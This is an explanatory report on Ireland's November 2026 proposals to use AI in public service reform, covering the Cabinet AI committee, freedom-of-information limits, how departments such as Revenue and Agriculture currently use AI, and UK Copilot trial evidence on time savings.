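# Ireland's November 2026 Proposals to Use AI to Rethink How Government Operates

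## The November 2026 paper and the committee it was written for

In November 2026, officials at Ireland's Department of Public Expenditure, Infrastructure, Public Service Reform and Digitalisation ("the Department") wrote a paper on using artificial intelligence (AI) to reform the public service. The paper was for a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, and due to meet on Monday 16 November. Two days before the meeting, The Irish Times reported in *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) that the main advice was that AI should prompt ministers to rethink how government works, and that citizens should get better services and shorter waiting times as a result. The officials also reportedly told ministers that the public service so far uses AI unevenly, and mostly for drafting and summarising text.

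The government does not appear to have released the paper, and as of early December 2026 no minister seems to have said what the committee made of it or confirmed that the meeting took place as scheduled. Without the text, outsiders cannot check whether the paper includes a budget or timetable, which services it would start with, or what evidence it gives for its view of current AI use. It is also unclear whether ministers were meant to make a decision or only discuss the paper. It is safest to read it as one department's advice, not as government policy.

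Some of the reported claims are easier to test than others. Whether public bodies use AI unevenly is a factual question, and other evidence bears on it. Public bodies generally know, or could find out, how long people wait for a decision or an appointment, so anyone could check in a few years whether waits had become shorter, though it would be harder to show that AI was the reason. The call to rethink how government operates is much vaguer. It could mean shortening a form or merging the work of several offices, and those projects would differ enormously in cost, legal difficulty and the number of people they upset.

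### The Department and the public service

The Department controls public spending and handles public servants' pay, which gives it some say in what every other department does. Its minister is Jack Chambers. Digitalisation is a recent addition to the job. In February 2025 the post was still called Minister for Public Expenditure, NDP Delivery and Reform. The NDP is the National Development Plan for public investment.

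The Department was active on AI well before the paper. In May 2025 Chambers launched the Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Service ("the Guidelines"), and public servants could also take free courses, according to gov.ie's *Minister Chambers launches guidelines on the use of AI*. On 11 November 2026, five days before the committee was due to meet, The Irish Times published *Government wants to use pay deal to drive digital transformation*, about a €5 billion agreement that also provides for new rosters, some covering a seven-day week. Chambers is responsible for both pay and public service reform, so it makes sense to read the paper and the pay deal together, although it is unclear whether either formally depends on the other.

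Ireland's civil service is the staff of government departments and offices, roughly 50,000 people. The public service has about 400,000 because it also includes health, education, the police, local government and state bodies. A paper on public service reform therefore concerns hospitals and schools as well as offices in Dublin. Even a very good tool for drafting letters would change a policy official's day far more than a nurse's.

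### Assistants and agents

The AI tools mostly use large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, summarise and answer questions. An AI assistant is a program of this kind that responds to requests from staff. For example, an official might paste in a forty-page submission, ask for a one-page summary, then read and correct the result. Officials still decide what happens next and do most of it themselves.

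An AI agent uses other software to carry out a task of several steps with little human direction. If someone applied for a home improvement grant, an agent could open the application, look up the property in another database, detect that a document is missing, write to the applicant for it, and send the complete file to an official. In late 2026 the best agents regularly complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a working day or longer.

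The Irish public service reportedly uses AI mostly for drafting and summarising, which is work for assistants rather than agents. It is not clear whether the paper is meant to encourage ministers to move towards agents. Rethinking how government operates could involve agents, but officials could also rethink a good deal without AI, for example by dropping steps that nobody needs. Agents raise harder questions because a program that acts on a citizen's file can do damage before anyone reads its output, whereas at least one person usually reads a bad summary before it can do any.

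### What a Cabinet committee can do

The Irish Cabinet, which is called the Government in the Constitution, has seven to fifteen members. Each must be a TD (a member of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament) or a senator. According to The Irish Times' *Ministers, super juniors and chief whips* (2025), ministers decide policy and agree proposals for legislation at Cabinet meetings, and each senior minister also runs a department.

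A Cabinet committee is a smaller group that the Government sets up to help with part of this work. *Cabinet Committees of the 35th Government* (gov.ie, 2025) gives the official definition: two or more members of the Government, possibly joined by the Attorney General (the Government's legal adviser) and ministers of state (junior ministers). In April 2025 the present government had twelve Cabinet committees, on subjects from housing to water quality. None had AI or public service reform as its named subject.

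The membership of the AI committee does not seem to be public, but it is probably similar to that of the older committees. Gov.ie's *Membership of Cabinet Committees of the 35th Government* lists the Taoiseach and the Tánaiste (the deputy prime minister) on all twelve. The ministers for finance and for public expenditure sit on all but one, a three-person group on government co-ordination. The other seats go to ministers whose departments have a stake in the subject. If the AI committee follows the same pattern, Chambers is a member and was due to discuss a paper from the Department that Chambers runs.

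The fullest public account of how these committees work is gov.ie's *Cabinet Committees of the 31st Government*, which covers an earlier government. Details may have changed since, though the basic arrangement probably has not. According to that account, each committee has a secretary, a high-ranking official of the Department of the Taoiseach, who briefs the Taoiseach on the committee's subject and chairs any group of senior officials that supports the committee. That group usually meets before the ministers do, and it can settle matters between departments that do not need ministers. Officials from several departments have therefore often had a chance to argue about a paper before it reaches ministers.

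The committee usually makes recommendations, because committees refer substantive issues to the full Government for approval unless the Government has expressly mandated them to decide. There is no public sign that the AI committee has such a mandate. For the paper to become policy in the ordinary way, a minister would have to bring a memorandum, a formal written proposal, to the Cabinet. According to its gov.ie page, the Government Secretariat circulates memoranda, prepares agendas and communicates decisions. The work would then return to individual ministers and their departments.

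This second stage exists because of collective responsibility, even though the most powerful ministers have probably heard the argument already. Under the Constitution, the Government acts as a single authority and its members answer together for all the departments of state, so a minister who does not sit on the AI committee would still have to defend its decisions. The *Cabinet Handbook*, the internal guide for ministers on gov.ie, applies the same principle to preparing business for Cabinet, although the Government may change the handbook's guidelines or set them aside in a particular case.

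A committee still matters. *Executive Capacity* (2022), part of an international comparison called the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), assesses how well governments carry out policy. It found that most Irish policymaking takes place in individual ministries and that governments routinely use Cabinet committees to coordinate them. A proposal to change how all departments work needs that kind of coordination. Agreement in the committee would not bind a reluctant department, but it would make refusing more awkward, especially with the Taoiseach in the chair.

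### How the AI committee came about

The committee was about a month old when the paper was ready. The Irish Times reported in *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026) that the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, was to bring plans for the committee to the Cabinet on Tuesday 13 October 2026. The Cabinet evidently agreed, since officials were writing for the committee by mid-November. The committee was to consider the regulation and impact of AI, a remit much wider than the public service, and outsiders cannot tell how high a priority it gives public service reform.

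The timing owed much to Ireland's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the second half of 2026, which included an international AI summit in Dublin on 14 October. The Anglo Celt, a regional newspaper, reported in *Ireland building an 'AI-ready nation'* (2026) that Niamh Smyth, the minister of state responsible for AI, spoke there of building an "AI ready nation". On the same day Martin announced a forum on AI's effects at work and, according to The Irish Times in *AI will not bring about 'displacement' in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026), played down the threat to public servants' jobs. The Anglo Celt also reported that day that thousands of public-sector workers were walking out in a dispute over pay.

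The government unveiled the committee on the eve of a summit, which invites some scepticism, because governments like to have something to announce. But the Department had a paper ready for it within five weeks, which suggests that at least one part of the government took it seriously. Giving the chair to the Taoiseach also carries some weight. The Taoiseach often chairs such committees, but not always, and in the 2025 list the Tánaiste chairs the committee on the economy. AI policy had earlier gone through an economic committee. When the government named an AI Advisory Council of outside experts in January 2024, the Department of Enterprise said the council would advise the government through the Cabinet Committee on the Economy and Investment, and individual ministers on request.

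Several other Irish bodies have similar names, and it is easy to confuse them with the Cabinet committee:

| Body | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | Ministers, with the Taoiseach in the chair | Considers AI policy and normally refers decisions to the full Cabinet |
| Oireachtas Committee on AI | Members of parliament (the Oireachtas) | Examines AI policy from outside the government |
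| AI Office of Ireland | A state body with its own board | Coordinates the application of new EU rules on AI |
| AI Advisory Council | Unpaid outside experts | Gives the government expert advice |

In June 2026, Martin appointed Naoise Ó Cearúil, a TD from Martin's own party who had worked in the AI industry, to chair the parliamentary committee (Fianna Fáil, *Ó Cearúil Appointed Chairperson of Oireachtas Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government appointed the AI Office's chairwoman and board in August (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). Neither body has the power to tell a department to redesign a service. The government also published a general plan with 90 actions in February 2026, the National Digital and AI Strategy, Digital Ireland ("the Strategy") (gov.ie, *Government publishes new digital AI strategy*).

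### Why the paper is not public

Article 28.4.3 of the Irish Constitution makes discussions at Government (Cabinet) meetings confidential. According to a September 2021 parliamentary text (Oireachtas, 2021), everyone must respect this confidentiality "in all circumstances" unless the High Court decides otherwise. The court can do so on two grounds, neither of which would cover curiosity about AI policy. The first is that a court needs the disclosure to administer justice, and the second is an overriding public interest, on the application of a tribunal inquiring into a matter of public importance.

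That rule concerns what ministers say to one another. For documents, the main law is the Freedom of Information Act 2014, which gives people a right to ask public bodies for their records, with exemptions. Section 28, in the text of the Law Reform Commission's *Freedom of Information Act 2014* (2014), allows the head of a public body to refuse a request for a record that a minister has submitted, or proposes to submit, to the Government for its consideration, if it was created for that purpose. A separate clause covers information for ministers to use solely for the business of a Government meeting.

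The exemption can cover a paper that went only to a committee. Section 28(6), as the Irish Statute Book gives it, defines "Government" to include a committee of the Government and "record" to include a preliminary draft. The Department's paper therefore seems to fall within the exemption, assuming that Chambers or another minister formally submitted it.

The exemption is also unusually hard to challenge. Under many freedom of information rules, an official who refuses a request has to show that release would do some harm, or has to weigh the harm against the public interest. The Information Commissioner, who hears appeals against refusals, explained why neither test applies here in *Mr Ken Foxe, Right to Know and Office of the Revenue Commissioners*, a case in which one of the disputed documents set out the Department of Finance's position on options before a group of officials. The Commissioner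 noted that section 28(1)(a) exempts a whole class of records regardless of their contents, with no public interest override. The Department could therefore lawfully refuse to release the paper even if a requester showed that it was harmless and of great public interest.

The Department could also choose to release the paper, because this exemption provides only that a head "may" refuse a request. There is a respectable case for withholding it. Officials tend to write more frankly about problems when they do not expect publication, and they might have softened the remark about uneven use in a public version. But withholding the paper prevents outsiders from checking the evidence for a change that would affect everyone who uses a public service. That seems a fairly serious drawback for a paper about AI in the public service, where the main question is whether the claimed benefits are real.

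The 2014 Act cut the exemption for government records from ten years to five, according to legalblog.ie's *FoI Limits & Exemptions*, so the paper would open to requests in late 2031 if ministers took a decision on it in November 2026. The Act counts even noting a record as a decision. The exemption also does not cover factual information already in the public domain, so if the Government publishes a decision that draws on the paper, the passages on how public bodies use AI now might come out sooner than the advice around them.

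Until then, news is most likely to come from parliamentary questions, though the answers tend to outline a committee's work and give little of its substance. When Mary Lou McDonald, a TD, asked in February 2025 when the Cabinet Committee on Northern Ireland would next meet, the reply in the Oireachtas' *Cabinet Committees* (2025) gave the date the committee was created, its remit and its members. In a similar answer about the Cabinet Committee on Health, recorded by the Oireachtas (2026), the Taoiseach added that the committee had last met on 2 March and listed the policy areas on which it received reports. A similar answer about the AI committee would at least show who sits on it and whether it met on 16 November.

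## How the Irish public service uses AI now

Much of the evidence for checking what the officials reportedly told ministers about current AI use also comes from parliamentary questions, in which TDs have asked departments which tools they have. A magazine has surveyed departments at least twice, and officials have given evidence to the Oireachtas committee on AI. These sources strongly support the claim that use is uneven. The claim that public servants use AI mostly for drafting and summarising is roughly right for office staff, but it leaves out some specialised systems that process hundreds of thousands of documents or messages a year.

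The unevenness was already well known. When Chambers launched the Guidelines in May 2025, RTÉ quoted him as calling AI "quite fragmented in the public sector right now" and saying the Guidelines would encourage broader use. Eighteen months later, the Department's own officials still described much the same unevenness. Either the Guidelines did little to increase AI use in the slower bodies, or the faster ones increased theirs even more.

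### What departments let their staff use

The broadest survey dates from January 2025, when Malcolm Byrne, a TD who later became the first chairman of the Oireachtas committee on AI, questioned 18 departments and 40 other public bodies. The Irish Times' *Government departments and agencies take mixed approach to AI, survey finds* (2025) reports that half the departments had provided or planned AI training, and about a third had or planned their own AI policy. About 60 per cent of the other bodies had or planned one. Their rules varied widely. The National Transport Authority prohibited generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, "by default", and the Agri-Food Regulator did not permit it. Teagasc, the farm research and advice body, was already using large language models. Byrne complained of "an abundance of caution".

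eolas Magazine's *Government survey* has more detail on individual departments, from statements they made up to 7 May 2025. James Geoghegan, another TD, also questioned departments that year, and the Irish Examiner's *Government criticised for not doing more to roll out AI* reported some of the answers. Together they give roughly this picture for 2025:

| Department | AI assistants and similar tools for staff | Other AI |
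|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Microsoft's Copilot Chat is the preferred tool, and a new policy encourages its use | Software checks company returns for signatures |
| Further and Higher Education | Limited use, including summarising text | None stated |
| Education | Small trial in the communications unit: transcribing, translating, editing | Completed a test on customer queries |
| Health | 25 staff trained as part of a test | None stated |
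| Social Protection | A small number of staff piloting office software with some AI features | Chatbot that helps the public use MyGovID, the state's login service |
| Transport | Staff assessing a free version of Copilot under strict controls | Test begun for the Coast Guard |
| Public Expenditure | No ChatGPT or similar for official business; looking at AI to summarise research | Pilot projects for use across government |
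| Agriculture | No generative AI | Six predictive and analytical uses |
| Children | No public chatbots for official business; policy in preparation | None stated |
| Housing | No AI for official business | Completed a test of Copilot on housing data |
| Defence | AI tools blocked by default on official devices | None stated |
| Culture | Occasional machine translation between Irish and English | Projects on census records and the Irish language |

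Four departments, including Justice and the Taoiseach's own, did not reply to eolas, and Finance declined to comment.

The departments that used assistants mostly used them to summarise, tidy up text and write first drafts, as officials later described. Several departments had not started using them. The statements give few figures, and the only firm one, Health's 25 trained staff, counts people on a course rather than people with a licence.

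These positions are now well over a year old, and departments have probably loosened some of them. In 2023, when eolas Magazine asked similar questions for *Government departments' AI approaches*, Health used no AI and Transport restricted access to AI tools by default. Both were running tests by 2025, but the change took them well over a year.

The Department of Enterprise went furthest in encouraging ordinary staff to use AI. In 2025 it replaced its 2023 policy with one that suggests using AI for research and first drafts of documents. Its minister, Peter Burke, said that staff "remain 100 per cent responsible for all outputs", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence to be used in drafting Government department documents*. Staff must also tell anyone reviewing a document that they used AI on it. The department chose Copilot Chat because it keeps departmental data private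 and does not use that data to train models. However, the department told eolas Magazine that it does not record exactly what individuals use AI for, so it could not have told the Cabinet committee how much of that use was drafting.

The answers also depend on what a department counts as AI, since an official who thinks of AI as chatbots will report less of it than one who includes any software that learns from data. According to the Oireachtas' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Department of Culture said in February 2025 that it used no AI tools in its operations, although it funded AI for the Irish language. Yet it told eolas that it sometimes used the European Commission's translation service, which it described as a form of AI.

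### The ban on AI-written answers

*Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reported in August that civil servants could use certain AI tools but that departments still forbade using them to generate answers to TDs or the media. Drafting these answers is one of civil servants' most repetitive writing jobs.

The ban probably dates from June 2023, when the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state's computer security agency, published guidance on generative AI. The guidance recommended against using it to answer parliamentary questions or public representations, or to help design or draft policy, according to a minister's written answer (Oireachtas, 2025). Some state companies set similar limits. The airport operator daa did not use AI for parliamentary answers but let staff use it for other work if they independently checked the output (daa,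 *Dail Question No*, 2025).

The number of parliamentary questions has risen sharply. Burne (2026), in *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*, reported in June that TDs had asked over 41,000 so far that year, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025. By the end of July the total was about 50,000, up from 40,400, a somewhat smaller increase. Part of the increase may have nothing to do with AI, because the present government took office only in late January 2025 and questions started late that year. But if AI does make questions quicker to write, officials who must answer without it will fall behind.

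The ban makes sense because an invented figure in a parliamentary answer would mean that a minister had misled the Dáil. That risk would be much smaller if an assistant only searched for earlier answers on the same subject and an official wrote the new one.

### Revenue: sorting taxpayers' messages

Revenue, the tax and customs authority, uses a language model to route queries sent through its online portal, MyEnquiries, which receives about 1.5 million a year. Taxpayers used to pick a category from a menu and often picked the wrong one, so staff had to pass the message around the organisation. Taxpayers now describe the problem in their own words, and the model sends the message to the section it predicts should deal with it, where a member of staff takes over.

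Ross (2025) reported in *The tAIxman* that Ruth Kennedy, a revenue commissioner, said the share of queries reaching the correct department had risen from 70 to 98 per cent. In eolas Magazine's *How Revenue uses AI to improve the user experience*, Revenue's chief technology officer, Vincent Duffy, said taxpayers had previously used the portal correctly 45 to 65 per cent of the time and that the success rate was now 94 to 97 per cent. Both sets of figures come from Revenue, and neither account explains how it measured them. The two sets may cover different periods or types of query.

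The improvement is large on either version. With 1.5 million queries a year, Kennedy's figures imply that misdirected messages fell from 450,000 to 30,000. Duffy's imply a fall from between 525,000 and 825,000 to between 45,000 and 90,000. This very likely saved some time. But the paper promises shorter waiting times, so the most important figure is how much sooner taxpayers got an answer. The routing figures do not show this, because a message can reach the right section quickly and then sit there for weeks.

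Staff also have an assistant called RevAssist, which Revenue introduced in June 2024. It gives short answers to employees' typed questions, based on Revenue's roughly 1,500 tax and duty manuals, with links to the source. Ross wrote that relying on curated information avoids the risk of "hallucination", or made-up answers. That seems too strong, since staff have to check the answers and can report mistakes. According to Ross, all 7,000 staff can use the tool, but it is less clear how many do.

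Revenue has since built what Kennedy calls an agentic model to draft the manuals themselves. Each year's Finance Bill changes the tax rules, so staff have to update the manuals. The model works from Revenue's own procedures to produce a draft that Kennedy estimates gets staff "70 per cent of the way", according to eolas Magazine's *Transforming the delivery of services with AI*. Staff review the draft, and senior officials review it again before publication.

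It is sometimes hard to tell which of Revenue's systems are in daily use. Ross said Revenue was already using AI to summarise telephone calls, with the call handler approving each summary. Duffy later said generative AI could do this. Revenue may only have trialled the summaries, since Kennedy told Ross's audience that its AI was "still very much in the proof-of-concept stage".

Revenue's senior officials consistently say that people make the decisions. In January 2026 Kennedy told the Oireachtas committee that Revenue did not use AI for "tax-related decisions", according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens information website reports 20% fall in traffic*. Revenue's internal auditors examined its controls on AI in 2025 and were due to report in early 2026, according to the Revenue Commissioners' *Audit Committee 2025 Annual Report*. An audit of controls would not necessarily check the routing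 figures.

Other bodies have built narrower assistants. The Passport Service has been piloting Ask Finn, an internal chatbot that helps officials process passports, according to RTÉ's *Passport Service, Revenue to discuss use of AI at Oireachtas committee*. The Citizens Information Board, which explains people's rights and entitlements, has a public tool called Ask CI. By January 2026 it had answered almost 3,000 questions in 1,300 sessions, very few for a national service. The board developed it partly because traffic to its website had fallen by 19 per cent in 2025, after search engines began to show AI summaries. Its chief executive, Graham Long, told the Oireachtas committee that these summaries were often out of date or wrong.

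### Farm grants and satellite checks

The Department of Agriculture told eolas that it used no generative AI, but it had six other uses for AI, including predicting outbreaks of tuberculosis in cattle and analysing images of crops for which farmers claim payments. Its minister had given the Oireachtas the same list in November 2023, so the department had adopted AI early but had not clearly expanded its use since then.

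One of the six is SmartText, which analyses the text of documents in grant applications to find possible data breaches. Farmers or their agents sometimes upload the wrong document, and if it contains another person's details, the department has a breach to deal with. Version 1, a company that helped build the system, says in *Automating Compliance and Security in Agriculture with Smart Text* that these mistakes were the reason for it. The department says that people review the results of all its AI systems.

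An official told RTÉ that finding potential breaches now took minutes instead of weeks. The claim is plausible, because software can read documents much faster than a person, but it comes from the department and is only about detection. The number of recorded breaches did not clearly fall. Agriland's *Nearly 460 DAFM data breaches since 2016* (2024) lists 62 in 2022, 89 in 2023 and 69 in part of 2024. These figures cover the whole department, and better detection may raise the count by finding breaches that staff would have missed, so they can't be used to confirm or refute the claim that SmartText prevents breaches.

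The status of the grant-checking work is also somewhat unclear. The minister listed text analysis as in use in 2023. In May 2025, *Artificial intelligence already in use in many parts of public service* (The Irish Times) said the department was still "developing" a tool to find errors in applications and cut processing times. This may be a separate tool or an extension of SmartText. By October 2025, the Oireachtas committee had heard that the department was using AI for certain grant applications. It is not clear how much sooner farmers were getting paid.

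The department also uses AI to help determine which land is eligible for payments. The Area Monitoring System compares regular satellite images of farmland with what farmers have declared on their applications for income support. EU rules have required such monitoring since January 2023, according to Agriland's *What is artificial intelligence being used for at the DAFM?*. This use of AI is much more closely tied to decisions about people's money than a chatbot that edits letters, and it has attracted less attention.

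The Companies Registration Office, part of the Department of Enterprise, uses machine learning to check whether companies have signed their annual returns in the right places. It ran every return it received in 2022, more than 240,000 in total, through the system. The officials' description is fair if it refers to what most staff do with AI, but drafting may well account for a minority of the cases in which AI is used.

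### Immigration

AI in immigration has a less comfortable history. In 2023 the Department of Justice told eolas that its only such tool was a pilot chatbot on the immigration website, which followed set rules to give people the kind of answers found on an FAQ page. Dublin Inquirer's *Was the Department of Justice using experimental chatbots to give immigration advice?* found that one chatbot, Tara, was pitched partly on its benefit to contact centres, where staff answer the same questions repeatedly.

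But if the answer is wrong, the applicant suffers. The same article describes a chatbot for the International Protection Office, which handles asylum claims, that came with a disclaimer of responsibility. Senator Lynn Ruane objected that desperate people would rely on such tools and that nobody would be accountable for bad advice. Her objection is serious because someone new to the country may have no way to check what a government website says, whereas an official can check an assistant's poor summary against the original.

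By September 2026, debate had moved to a more consequential use of AI. In *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*, McNally (2026) reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, had criticised the department's use of AI to manage applicants' status, saying that shortcomings in the system posed "a real risk of harm" to some of the most vulnerable people in society. The risk depends largely on what officials do after the software has run. If it only sorts files, someone should notice most errors when they open one, but an error in a person's recorded status could affect their right to work before anyone noticed.

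The department does not seem to have published error rates for the chatbots or the newer system, or evidence that applicants wait less. Without this information, it is hard to confirm the ICCL's warning or assess the department's case for the system.

### Scans at the Mater hospital

The Mater hospital in Dublin uses AI to look for emergencies on scans. The software flags signs of bleeding inside the skull or blood clots in the lungs within two or three minutes of receiving a completed scan. A radiologist still reads the scan. The flag is presumably meant to get the most urgent scans read first.

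The results that have circulated are the hospital's own, which Barry Lowry, the government's chief information officer, repeated in November 2024 in his presentation *AI* (2024). After a trial from April to August that year, the hospital had put the software into use across its radiology department. The software had correctly flagged over 700 problems, including about 500 bleeds and 200 clots. About 50 of the clots were on scans of out-patients being examined for something else. This is perhaps the most impressive result, because staff may not have been in a hurry to read those scans.

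The hospital also reported an accuracy of more than 90 per cent and significantly faster reports. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the software missed and how many false alarms it raised. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the software correctly classifies 90 per cent of the scans with a bleed and 90 per cent of those without. It would find 45 bleeds and miss five, but it would also flag 95 scans without a bleed, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct. The Mater's software may do much better than this. Even software that performed as in the example could be worth having, because an early warning might save a life and a false alarm takes a radiologist only a little time to check.

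Like the Mater's system, the work at St Vincent's, another Dublin hospital, has no connection with drafting. In May 2025 staff there were exploring whether AI could help perform heart ultrasound scans and reduce waiting times. A description of AI use based mainly on departments would miss work like this.

### Why some bodies are ahead

Poor data is one of the better-documented reasons. Marianne Cassidy, the Department's assistant secretary for public service transformation, told the Oireachtas committee in October 2025 that the public sector had run 30 to 40 AI pilots, with mixed results. According to the Irish Examiner's *Artificial intelligence not the 'the be all and end all'*, Cassidy said that "the output was not very good if the data was not in good order", and named Revenue and Agriculture as the leaders. Duffy said, for example, that if an organisation leaves several old drafts of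 a document where the AI can read them, the AI will treat all of them as true.

Lowry's presentation lists three pilots that the Department ran itself: a customer service chatbot, a research assistant for policy staff and a searchable knowledge database. The wider aim, according to the OECD's *Use case pilots* (2025), was to create "building blocks" that many departments could reuse without depending on one supplier. The OECD entry lists the work as active but gives no results. Lowry also told the committee about a chatbot pilot with Dublin City University students who wanted to start businesses. The designers thought they had allowed for everything, but the serious students found the chatbot patronising.

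Security advice held many departments back from using AI, and the Department contributed to the limited use that its officials later reported to ministers. Its Office of the Government Chief Information Officer supplies a shared computer system to other departments. Defence told eolas in 2025 that this office, following NCSC advice, did not allow AI tools by default on official devices. Reluctant local managers were therefore not the only obstacle. The caution may have been justified, since staff could easily have pasted confidential files into a public chatbot.

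Skills are another constraint. Kennedy said that the civil service cannot hire all the technical staff it needs at the pay it can offer, so Revenue brings in consultants while keeping control of its data and system design. Smaller bodies would probably find that harder. eolas Magazine reported that the health service has set up an AI and Automation Centre of Excellence to give staff expertise and support. A regulator with a few dozen employees could hardly do the same.

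There is less evidence on licence fees. Transport said in 2025 that it had allocated no budget for further AI projects, and the version of Copilot it was testing was free. Revenue's experience suggests that the purchase price may not be the main problem. Kennedy said that implementation makes up about 20 per cent of a system's cost and maintenance 80 per cent, with charges that rise with use. Kennedy also said that Revenue had sometimes had to change a working model because the supplier had changed its product. The Department has since consulted suppliers about a central purchasing arrangement.

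Some of the unevenness is sensible. Revenue and Agriculture receive huge numbers of similar messages and forms, so software that sorts or checks them is useful there. A small policy unit has much less to automate. The differences are more worrying when two bodies do nearly the same work and one bans the tools that the other encourages.

### Comparison with other workers

About a third of Irish workers say they use AI in their work, and almost half of those, or roughly one worker in six, use it every day, according to The Irish Times' *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds* (2026). The figures come from the Working in Ireland Survey, which covers both parts of the island. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy published the report on AI in September 2026, but the title of its *Working in Ireland Survey 2025* (2026) suggests that the answers date from 2025.

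These figures cannot fairly be compared directly with the departments' statements, because the survey covers what workers reported doing and the statements describe what departments officially allow. Some civil servants probably use AI on their own phones regardless of policy, and a department that bans it cannot easily tell.

Trinity College Dublin's *AI Economy in Ireland 2026* (2026), produced with Microsoft Ireland, found AI tools in active use at about 43 per cent of private organisations and 36 per cent of public ones. The survey covered only 250 organisations, so chance could easily account for the seven-point gap, even if half of them were public. Microsoft also sells many of the tools in question. On this evidence, the public sector may be a little behind the private sector, but it is not obviously far behind.

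### Whether anyone keeps count

There appears to be no public central count of the AI systems or licences in the public service, or of the staff who use them. TDs have been gathering information through parliamentary questions. In spring 2026 Naoise Ó Cearúil, now the Oireachtas committee's chair, asked how many staff in the Department of Health and its agencies had received training in AI, data or digital skills over the past year, as the HSE's *Question from Deputy Naoise Ó Cearúil* (2026) shows. A July question paper from the Oireachtas (2026) listed a question for Chambers about progress in adopting AI across the whole public service.

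The Department may have better unpublished figures, and the paper may have used them. If not, its officials were relying on much the same incomplete figures as everyone else. The Oireachtas committee's first interim report made 85 recommendations, including a national AI risk register, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*. That register would not necessarily record how many people use a tool or how much time it saves them. A short annual return from each public body, listing its AI systems, their users and any measured results, would cost little and would show within a year or two whether the slower bodies were catching up.

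## What drafting and summarising tools save

Irish departments have published little about how much time their AI assistants save. The best evidence comes from the UK and Australia, whose governments gave thousands of office staff the same assistant in 2024 and asked what difference it made. Most staff liked it, and on average they thought it saved them between 20 minutes and an hour a day. The evidence that their departments got more done is much weaker, partly because hardly anyone collected data on this.

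The assistant was Microsoft 365 Copilot, a paid product that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Excel and can use any work files the user has permission to open.

### How to measure a saving

The cheapest way to measure the time saved is to ask staff. This covers all their work, but they have to guess how long a task would have taken without the assistant. People who enjoy the tool are probably more likely to answer the survey, and those who hope to keep a licence have a reason to give a high estimate. Most of these errors make the saving look bigger than it is.

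Researchers can instead set people a task and time them. That removes the guessing, but the researchers choose the tasks, and they may choose ones that suit AI. Timing a task also doesn't measure how often it comes up. Halving the time it takes to write a report helps someone who writes one every day far more than someone who writes one a year.

With either method, a comparison group without the tool helps, because staff might have become faster or slower anyway. But the groups may differ from the start. If licences go to volunteers, the users will tend to be people who like new technology, and they may also be quicker or have different work. Allocating licences by lottery would largely solve this.

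The public has most reason to care about output, such as the number of applications an office decides correctly with a given number of staff. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician's Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025) explains that output depends on the amount of labour and capital and on how efficiently an organisation combines them. But an office might close 5 per cent more cases because it received simpler ones or got a new manager, and the increase could be wrongly attributed to AI. Measuring output can also miss real gains, for example in policy advice, which has no sensible unit to count.

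### The UK trials

The best-known figure, 26 minutes a day, comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The service ran a trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024 with 20,000 staff in twelve organisations, including the tax authority and the Home Office. Towards the end, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they chose a band for their average daily time saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. Analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the results. About 17 per cent of users noticed no clear saving, and more than a third put theirs above half an hour.

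The average probably overstates what a typical licence saved. Only about 80 per cent of licence holders had used Copilot in the previous 30 days, whereas 98 per cent of survey respondents had used it. If the inactive fifth saved nothing and the rest saved as much as the respondents, the average would be about 21 minutes. It would be lower still if users who didn't answer the survey saved less than those who did. The trial also had no comparison group.

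The UK government announced the result as a saving of nearly two working weeks per person per year. This understated the Government Digital Service's figure of 13 days, which is more than two and a half working weeks.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) has much more detail on individual tasks. The department had 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024, and gave about 70 per cent to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. Analysts asked everyone with a licence to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. Staff also recorded whether they had used the result, and whether they would have done the task at all without Copilot.

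Those last two questions lowered the estimated savings. If an official spends half an hour on a summary with Copilot and thinks it would have taken two hours by hand, the analysts counted a saving of an hour and a half only if the official used the summary and would have written it without Copilot. Otherwise, they counted a loss of half an hour. After this adjustment, the average saving from editing a document fell from 1.7 hours to 0.4, and from brainstorming it fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5. The saving from drafting fell only slightly, from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Copilot saved no time on presentations, and scheduling meetings took longer with it. The adjustment may undervalue extra work, since a summary that nobody would otherwise have written can still be useful.

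Multiplying each adjusted average by the number of times staff recorded the task gives about 610 hours across the 300 diaries, or roughly two hours per person per week. This is about 24 minutes a day, close to the cross-government figure. However, these are also staff estimates, and only 32 per cent of licence holders returned a usable diary. Volunteers were about twice as likely to return one as randomly chosen staff. Only 30 per cent of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day.

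The analysts checked the diaries by watching eleven people do short exercises, six with Copilot and five without. A second analyst then scored the work out of five without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot (min:sec) | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
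| Making a slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each average comes from two or three people, so one slow reader could account for much of the gap in summarising. Copilot users finished the slide exercise nearly eight minutes sooner, but their work was much less accurate, so measuring time alone can be misleading.

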